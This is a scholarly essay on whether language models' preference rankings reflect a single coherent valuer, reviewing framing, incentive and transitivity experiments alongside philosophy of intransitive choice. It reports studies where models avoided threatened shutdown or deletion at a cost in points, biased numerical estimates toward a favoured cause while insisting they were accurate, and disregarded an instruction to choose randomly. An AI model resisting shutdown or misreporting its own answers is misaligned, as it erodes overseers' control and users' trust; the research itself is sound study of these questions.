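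The case for an evaluative standpoint is weaker if a ranking changes with a role that seems irrelevant to it. Writing a school essay seems irrelevant to whether preventing AI self-modification matters more than preventing one death. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing self-modification higher for six of seven world regions in the school essay framing, for two in the video script framing, and for none in the other framings.

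The shifts follow a pattern. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked Global South countries higher in the video script and Global North countries higher in the bare question. But we would expect a pattern both from a single valuer adapting to each task and from a model imitating the usual author of each kind of text. The video script also makes the model speak in the first person as the user, which is close to assigning a persona, and personas alone can reorder a ranking. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the framings changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what users expect.

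The data are public, so researchers could apply the economists' test for couples to them, using the framings in place of price changes. If all the choice rates shifted proportionally, that would point to a blend of fixed rankings rather than a single valuer responding to each task's demands.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Even a ranking that held in every context might affect only a model's answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four domains: lives saved across religions, lives saved across nationalities, lives saved across animal species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices well, with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

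The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For every task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promise. The researchers used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt:

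| First version compared with second | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so any effect is small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, while 25 showed one for the appeal for effort.

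Wider gaps in utility between the two outcomes did not produce wider gaps in essay quality, and essays for highly ranked outcomes were no better than essays for a competition with no stated outcome. These results count against the explanation that the two outcomes were too similar because saving people of any nationality is worth some effort. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either. The models could have written better essays, since the appeal for effort raised quality above the baseline and the preferred outcomes did not.

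### Did the models believe the promise?

A person who thought the sponsor was fictional would have no reason to work harder for the sponsor's money. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful causes, presented in much the same competition prompt, did make the work worse. This shows that the models took in the text about the outcome, but they may not have believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with things like weapons, so mentioning weapons could make a model reluctant even in an obvious fiction.

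Better evidence comes from an experiment in which models did respond to an equally unlikely promise. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said he and a friend had a bet and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. The user had asked for the most accurate estimate, and the Claude models often insisted in their reasoning that they were giving one.

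Disbelief therefore doesn't seem enough to stop a promised outcome from affecting what a model does. But the two experiments differ in other ways. A model can secure the good donation by changing a number, but to win a writing competition it has to outdo rivals it can't see. The models also differed, and the writing study included no Claude or Gemini model.

The giraffe estimates also may not reflect the models' own values. The bias was at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and his friend would have to run 200 metres naked. The models may have been trying to spare the user something unpleasant, which could be a value of theirs or a trained habit of pleasing people.

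### Is good writing a sign of motivation?

A conscientious translator does her best whichever charity gets her fee. If models are similarly committed to good work, their preferences among outcomes might not affect its quality. Zhou and Ackerman's models clearly could do better work when asked, but the request for effort may have changed their idea of what the user wanted. It made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, with rarer vocabulary, and the judges tended to favour longer entries. A model could care a great deal about winning without realising that it should write this way.

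Persistence is a more direct sign of motivation, because a model can try again without knowing how to write better. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to use a payment tool to send a small sum in Bitcoin to a named recipient. The tool always failed, and they counted how many times each model tried. They separately asked each model how much it would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between liking and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about fifteen recipients, chance could plausibly produce a correlation of up to roughly 0.5, so the result is clear only for Claude.

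Their strongest result comes from a test in which models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, were asked to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it had a tool that returned the exact time, which it could have used to randomise, it still favoured the activities it had rated highly (a correlation of 0.53), often by checking the time before deciding which digits would count for which option. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

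Here a preference influenced behaviour against an explicit instruction, which is much closer to what we expect of values than a better essay would be. However, a model might rate hunting trips low because it thinks they are bad for the user, and GPT-5.5's ratings of what would be good for the user predicted its picks almost as well as its own preferences did. When GPT-5.5 had the time tool, though, only its own preferences still predicted its picks after the researchers controlled for the other rating. The effect also varied between models, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

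### Advice, refusals and accuracy

The same ranking can predict some kinds of behaviour but not others. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models from two companies compare 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When asked how to divide $100,000, the models also recommended giving more to the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91.

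These figures are high partly because the questions are similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both call for a judgment about which organisation is better, and a model could answer both from what it has read about their reputations. The advice affects the user, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would make an effort to help the organisations it favours.

Refusals are further from the original question because the model refuses without being asked for a ranking. All five models more often refused to advise on recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A preference could explain this, but so could training models to be wary of controversial organisations, which would both lower an organisation's rank and make models refuse more often.

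The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers measured the quality of the models' work. They gave the models reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One leaned the other way, and two showed no relationship. The researchers also found no effect on longer tasks involving web research and computer security, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

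Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done, or that the preferences may be learned associations that are consistent but too shallow to motivate anything. Comparing versions of a model with more and less helpfulness training would help distinguish these explanations. If the training overrides the preferences, they should affect the model's work more in versions with less of it.

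The link between a general ranking and a particular act can be weak in people as well as in machines. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad personality traits predict people's specific behaviour only weakly, and that asking about an intention to do a specific thing works considerably better. A person's ranking of 500 outcomes might not predict the quality of their translations, so it would be unfair to demand that a model's ranking do so.

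But some of the gap in language models seems to lie between answering questions and acting, whatever the level of generality. Abels and colleagues estimated models' priorities from 15 standard economic tests of preferences and from three games involving shared resources. The tests covered the same priorities as the games, such as one's own payoff and the environment, yet they did not consistently predict how the language models played. Behavioural models fitted to play in one game did partly predict play in the others. This suggests that something carries over between situations in which a language model has to act, and that the standard tests may not measure it well.

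### Choosing a task and then doing it

One way to close the gap is to give the choice consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues required 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. The models picked between a shorter and a longer batch of the same work, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. At similar output lengths, models generally chose the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

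Cycles were also rarer in the task choices of more capable models, so the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found extends beyond hypothetical outcomes like receiving a kayak. The experiment shows that a preference can determine what a model does next. It doesn't test whether the model would give up anything to get its preferred task, since both options were freely available.

### Giving up points

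Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, put a price on preferences. Their models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with instructions to get as many as possible. Choosing 3 also brought a threatened cost: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the cost or reward from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level. Eight models and six categories made 48 combinations, and for each one they fitted

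log-odds of choosing 3 = β₀ + β₁ × intensity.

Intensity had a significant effect in 23 combinations, but to count as coherent, a combination also had to show a sizeable change that was either gradual or a single sharp switch. According to the abstract, five combinations (10.4 per cent) met this standard. The figure in the introduction is 8.3 per cent, which would be four. The full results include one gradual case and four sharp ones, so five is correct, and the introduction may have left out the gradual case.

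The standard is too strict in one respect, because it makes no allowance for chance. Both accepted patterns require that the rate of choosing 3 never move in the wrong direction between neighbouring levels. A model whose true rate falls in ten equal steps from 95 to 5 per cent would usually fail with 50 answers at each level, because random variation would reverse at least one step about three times in four.

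Cases that fail this way go into a tier for "weak" trade-offs, even when the effect is large. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as the threatened restriction on its capabilities varied, but the researchers classified this as weak. Of the 17 combinations in that tier, 11 had rates that moved by at least 70 percentage points. Adding these to the original five would give 16 of 48. Some of the 11 may be truly erratic, and a test that allowed for sampling error could identify them. The researchers call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

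The other 26 combinations showed no trade-off, which Mikaelson and colleagues take as a sign that the models lack a preference structure. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which never responded to intensity, may have just followed the instruction to maximise its points. Its choices would be coherent if it cared more about the points than the threats, or if it didn't believe the threats, which the researchers had no means of carrying out.

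A coherent pattern may also arise without a trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 chose 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and stopped once there was any chance. This counts as one of the five successes, but the model could have a fixed aversion to being deleted and not be weighing the risk against the points. Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing 3 until the chance of deletion reached 50 per cent, which looks more like a trade-off.

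Models might also avoid shutdown or deletion only because these would stop them from earning points later. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which they took as partial support for the idea. But they used only 10 answers per level, and the estimated effect barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample probably explains the loss of significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses stayed much the same in all six categories, as expected if it was not playing for future points. The original classification had put four of those six responses in the weak tier.

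## Whether coherence is necessary or sufficient for a standpoint

A short program that sorts names alphabetically can answer forced pairwise choices. Given Baker and Singh, it picks Baker. It gets a perfect score for transitivity because its choices never form a cycle, for utility fit because a utility function based on each name's place in the alphabet predicts all of them, and for test-retest agreement because it gives the same answers every time. But nobody thinks the program has a point of view about names.

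The sorter can't handle gambles, but a spreadsheet could. Suppose someone fills a column with random numbers, one for each of 500 outcomes, and adds a formula that multiplies the numbers by probabilities. The spreadsheet would then choose between gambles exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does.

The sorter and the spreadsheet succeed for the same reason. Any rule that gives each option its own number and picks the option with the higher one is transitive, as Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. So transitive choices are good evidence that something scores the options separately, but the score could measure anything. Chawla and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations came from a single ranking, as did its answers about whom a runaway car should hit. In the second case they recorded the person sacrificed as the winner, so the person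 with the highest "utility" is the one the model is most willing to sacrifice. We know this isn't the model's favourite person only because we know the question.

### Order from a budget

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a group can behave in an orderly way even if its members choose at random. He imagined shoppers who pick blindly from all the combinations of goods they can afford. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, works through the case of two goods. If a shopper has income I, the first good costs p, and a random share α of her income goes on the second good, she buys

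x = I(1 − α) / p

units of the first. When α averages one half, shoppers buy I/(2p) on average, which falls as the price rises. This is exactly what they would buy if they all maximised a certain textbook utility function.

Peck simulated such shoppers with an income of 100. Of the 14 he lists, eight bought more at a higher price at least once. But the average purchase across the whole simulation fell from 42.6 units at a price of 1 to 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4. The budget produces this decline, because shoppers can afford fewer units at a higher price. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) adds that the shoppers could each decide in a different way, or hardly decide at all. It concludes that market data then reveal little about what individuals judge to be good for them.

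Becker's result raises the question of whether something other than the chooser's values could have produced the order in its choices, though the result doesn't carry over directly to forced pairwise choices, where random answers produce plenty of cycles. In the experiments on language models, the list of outcomes could account for some of the order. Almost any system that has learned which events people describe as good news will rank half a million dollars above an asteroid strike, whatever it values.

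### Preferences taken from a paragraph

Language models can also pick up a preference from a few lines of text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one to one. They added that people had been found to prefer, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

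When the sure sum was also 10, 37.5 per cent of runs followed the reported preference, taking the sure sum if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. When the sure sum was only 5, so that following the preference halved the expected payoff, 17.0 per cent still did so. In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that they like Tenits, because they may have wanted the larger sum. The effect was about as large, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated the choice as a preference for Tenits.

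Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Its coefficient, λ, is 1 for someone who weighs them equally. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after it read that most people in an experiment had been loss averse, and about 0.93 after it read that most had been gain seeking. Changing the stated number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

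In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real scientific papers. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after one that reported strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's λ varied much less, between 1.05 and 1.17. These results are less striking because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as a request to choose as the people in the abstract did.

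These preferences are orderly enough to summarise with a single number, but that number changes with what the model has just read. If having preferences that fit a utility function were enough for a standpoint, GPT-4o would acquire a new standpoint with every abstract it read. People also pick up tastes from others, but a taste usually becomes someone's own by lasting and by affecting other things they do. Each run was one short session, so the experiments could not show whether the adopted preferences would last. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less suggestible.

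### What the interpretationist concedes

Interpretationists have a good reply to the examples of the sorter and the spreadsheet. On their view, a system values something only if that is the best explanation of its behaviour. Alphabetical order already explains everything the sorter does, so attributing a fondness for early letters would add nothing. Someone who values her garden, by contrast, waters it, turns down a holiday in July, asks a neighbour for advice and is upset when frost kills the beans. All of this would be hard to explain without mentioning that she cares about the garden.

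Even on this reply, coherent choices are not sufficient for a standpoint. Having a standpoint depends on how wide a range of behaviour the values explain, and a low cycle rate is at most a small part of that range.

Language models behave in far more varied ways than a sorter does, so they don't fail as obviously. But this variety has to be connected to the particular ranking. A model that can write poetry and repair software may also rank Houston above Boise by population, and its other abilities don't make that ranking a preference. Models' rankings of outcomes do affect some other behavior, such as the advice they give. But when Zhou and Ackerman promised models a highly ranked outcome for a winning essay, the essays were no better. An interpretationist should therefore be much less confident about a model's ranking of 500 outcomes than about the gardener.

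### People whose choices form cycles

Coherence might still be necessary for a standpoint. Wasson and colleagues take this position on moral judgment. They say transitive choices don't prove that a model weighs moral values, but nobody should say it does if its choices fit no ordering. We can test this claim on people, who have standpoints if anyone does.

Tversky designed an experiment to produce cycles, using the gambles that Song and colleagues later gave to language models. Each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles, and had them make each choice twenty times over five weeks.

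One student chose the larger prize over the next one down 75 to 85 per cent of the time. But the same student chose the smallest prize, which had the best odds, over the largest 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who seemed prone to cycles, 15 out of 36, and 30.7 per cent of their triples were intransitive. None of them had noticed, and some firmly denied it and asked to see the record. One said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule that seemed to lie behind the choices, ignoring small differences in ability, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

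This student clearly had views about who deserved a place, and could reflect on them. He regarded the cycle as an error but stood by the rule that produced it. Without a standpoint, there would have been nothing for the mistake to conflict with.

Tversky's theory explains why such cycles are hard to avoid. People often compare options one feature at a time and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more features, this method guarantees transitivity only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Someone who ignores small differences, or gives large ones extra weight, will have a cycle somewhere if the options are varied enough. The alphabetical sorter is transitive because it doesn't add up differences across features.

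### Were the cycles real?

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that researchers had mistaken changing preferences for cyclic ones. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses whichever place is closer. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time, so her student mistakenly thinks she is irrational.

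The researchers therefore tested whether Tversky's data could come from a mixture of orderings. Six of the eight students had choice rates outside what a mixture allows, but by the researchers' count only one student's rates were further outside than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. Only two of the 54 clearly violated the mixture model, and both came from the same student.

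Their results also show that counting cycles can be misleading. Each set contained 200 triples of single answers. One set that fitted the mixture model perfectly had 49 cycles, while the two that failed to fit it had 29 and 46. A person who is nearly undecided between all the gambles will produce many cycles by chance.

Later work doesn't entirely settle the matter. *Risky decision making* notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for preferences that change but stay transitive. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reviewed Bayesian analyses of Tversky's experiment and four replications. For about a quarter of the participants, there was strong evidence against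 a mixture of transitive rankings.

A minority of people probably have real cycles in their preferences over gambles like these. If so, transitivity isn't necessary for a standpoint, since these people clearly value things. Even if every participant had been transitive, that would not show that a valuer has to be, only that humans are.

### Options that resist ranking

Transitivity can also fail because a forced choice requires a ranking that the chooser doesn't have. In a familiar example, a woman is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and thinks neither is better. A slightly better-paid clarinet job is clearly better than the original one, but she still doesn't think it is better than law. If law and the original clarinet job had been exactly equal in value, the raise would have made the clarinet job better than law.

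Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In her best-known argument, she compares Mozart with a very bad sculptor, who is clearly the lesser artist. If we improve the sculptor in small steps, we eventually reach someone as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

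A forced choice hides all of this. Suppose the woman always picks the better-paid clarinet job over the original one but chooses at random, with equal odds, whenever law is an option. Her answers to the three questions will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Her choice rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail the strong condition by 0.5. If she instead settled the two hard choices by habit, always picking law over the better-paid clarinet job and the original clarinet job over law, her answers would always form a cycle and no ordering would fit them. By Wasson and colleagues' standard, we could not then say that she was weighing her options, though she may have weighed them carefully.

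Regenwetter and colleagues make a related criticism of forced choice. Five options can be ranked without ties in 120 ways, but there are more than a thousand times as many transitive patterns if the chooser can also be indifferent or have no preference. Choices that fit none of the 120 rankings may therefore still come from transitive preferences. They recommend letting participants say they are indifferent, which would be easy with language models too.

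### The self-torturer and the ambivalent

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, describes a cycle of preferences that seems reasonable at every step. A man wears a pain-causing device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers to take the money each time. By the end he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to 0.

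Critics reply that some of the steps must make the pain worse, because a thousand steps that made no difference could not add up to agony. If so, the man is wrong about some of his choices. But neither side doubts that he values money and dislikes pain. Quinn's solution is for him to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and stick to it, which assumes that he has a standpoint and needs to protect it.

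A common measure of coherence, the share of triples that form a cycle, would barely register the problem. Suppose the man prefers the higher setting, which pays more, whenever two settings are no more than 50 apart, and the lower setting otherwise. Only about 0.7 per cent of all possible triples of the 1,001 settings would form a cycle. This is within the range that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest language models, even though the man's preferences would lead him from comfort to agony.

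People can also value things that conflict. Someone may care deeply about living near her parents and about living abroad, and endorse both attachments. Harry Frankfurt saw such ambivalence as a division in the will. Patricia Marino argued in 2011 that two values conflict in this way when no possible situation could satisfy both, and that holding them need not be irrational or divide the self. In an experiment, she might choose a job near home after a phone call from her mother and a job overseas after reading a travel magazine. A statistician might find two rankings in her choices, but she would hold both and could explain why each job appeals to her.

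### The coherence that valuing needs

None of these cases shows that a valuer could be completely incoherent. A man might say he values honesty but never treat a statement's being a lie as a reason not to make it, feel nothing when he deceives a friend, and also insist that honesty is worthless. At some point we should stop calling his values inconsistent and say that he doesn't value honesty. An interpretationist would add that his behaviour supports attributing this value to him no better than it supports attributing the opposite.

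For Street, part of what it is to judge is not knowingly holding two directly conflicting judgments. Even a critic can accept this minimal requirement. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, for example, allows that a diner who judges that she ought to choose each of two dishes over the other may be too confused to have made a judgment at all. It distinguishes her from someone who is undecided and tries out both judgments without accepting either.

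This minimum is much weaker than transitivity over a long list. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form about 20.7 million triples, too many for anyone to consider at once. Someone's preferences could contain thousands of cycles without that person ever being aware of a conflict. Marino's ambivalent person doesn't violate the minimum either, because she can have a reason to stay and a reason to leave without judging that she ought to do both.

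Wasson and colleagues mention the money pump, the classic argument against cyclic preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what he started with, but poorer. This is a good reason to avoid cycles, but it can't show that people with cyclic preferences have no values, because the pump works only if the person cares enough about each swap to pay for it.

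### Which coherence each account requires

Whether coherence is necessary or sufficient depends on what has to cohere and who the valuer is supposed to be.

| Kind of coherence | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive choices among a few options | No, as Tversky's students show | No, as the sorter shows |
| Transitive choices among hundreds of options | No. Interpretationists need only enough order for values to explain behaviour well | No. Interpretationists also require a wide range of other behaviour |
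| No direct conflict between judgments held in full awareness | Yes, for Street | No. Something that makes no judgments has no conflicts |
| Agreement among all of an agent's judgments | No. Street allows for mistakes, and Rovane requires a commitment to unity, not success | For Street, yes, but only because they are already evaluative judgments |
| Coherence within one persona | If the persona is the valuer, only as much as the account requires of any valuer | No, if it consists only of orderly choices |
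| Coherence across personas | Only if the whole model is supposed to be one valuer | No. Personas could all agree about the sizes of cities |

Korsgaard's view doesn't fit neatly into the table, because she requires unity in how an agent acts. Transitive choices don't establish that unity, since a lookup table could make them too.

What counts as a failure also depends on whether the valuer is the Assistant persona or the whole model. If it is the Assistant, the evil persona's opposite preferences are not a flaw in the Assistant's standpoint, just as a villain's values are not a flaw in the novelist's morals. If the whole model is supposed to be a single valuer, those preferences have to be explained, perhaps as a performance.

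### How much coherence counts as evidence

Something that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still be evidence. Wet pavements don't prove that it has rained, but they make it more likely. How much a finding E should change our minds depends on how probable it is on each hypothesis:

new odds of one valuer = old odds × P(E given one valuer) / P(E given the rivals).

The rivals here include a mixture of orderings and a system that predicts which answers people expect. Suppose we start out 30 per cent confident that a single valuer is behind a model's choices, which is odds of 3 to 7. These invented figures show how much different findings would matter:

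| Probability given one valuer | Probability given the rivals | Ratio | Confidence goes from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 19% |

Low cycle rates, good utility fit and high test-retest agreement probably belong in or near the top row. A population ranking would produce all three, and so would a mixture dominated by one ranking. For any random utility model, some mixture of rankings matches its choice rates exactly. Using several of these statistics helps less than it seems to. Ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise our confidence to about 42 per cent, but these findings overlap heavily because they all depend on how orderly and decisive the same answers are.

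The last row shows why very high scores need careful interpretation. Tversky's students were valuers, and their choices formed cycles. Suppose a person would have only an even chance of matching a model's consistency over 500 outcomes, while a system that looked up scores would nearly always match it. An extremely low cycle rate would then be evidence against the model valuing things as people do. Nobody seems to have given people the same 500 outcomes, so we don't know whether this applies.

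Researchers often compare their results with random choice, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Regenwetter and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets from random choice rates, excluding rates that the mixture model could produce. None fitted the model perfectly. Of the 54 real data sets, 36 did according to their table, but 23 according to their text. Either count favours the mixture model over the random alternatives by a ratio of more than 100. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six economic experiments that made a similar comparison with Becker's random shoppers.

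But hardly anyone now thinks that large language models answer at random. If random answering made up a twentieth of our confidence in the rivals, and the other rivals still had a 0.90 chance of producing the result, ruling out random answering would raise our confidence in one valuer only from 31 to 32 per cent.

Some findings would be much less likely if particular rival explanations were true. Very firm answers to close questions count against a mixture of many rankings, because nearly every ranking drawn from the mixture would have to put the options in the same order. GPT-5.2 gave fairly firm answers in the half of its moral choice sets that fitted one ranking at least nine times in ten. However, firm answers don't count against a factual ranking, which may produce even firmer ones.

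When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose leisure activities at random, it kept favouring the ones it had rated highly. This counts against another rival explanation, that the model only tries to give the expected answer, because such a system should have followed the instruction. The result is better evidence than any cycle rate that preferences affect what the model does. It is weak evidence that there is only one valuer, because several valuers who liked the same activities would produce the same bias.

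A version of the Tenits experiment could test whether models simply adopt whatever preferences they read about. Researchers could tell a model that most people prefer a new species to a fall in global poverty, then ask it to choose between them and to give advice on a related question. If models simply adopt such preferences, a model that understood the report would be unlikely to keep its original ranking in both answers. The original experiment couldn't test this because it used invented currencies, about which the models had no earlier preferences.

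Extra effort for a preferred outcome would also be unlikely under most of the rival explanations. Suppose a single valuer had a 50 per cent chance of writing noticeably better essays for outcomes it ranked highly, and the chance was 5 per cent under the rival explanations. Finding better essays would then have raised our confidence in a single valuer from 30 to 81 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement, which lowers it from 30 to 18 per cent. The fall would be smaller for someone who thought a valuer might well disbelieve the promise or do its best work regardless.
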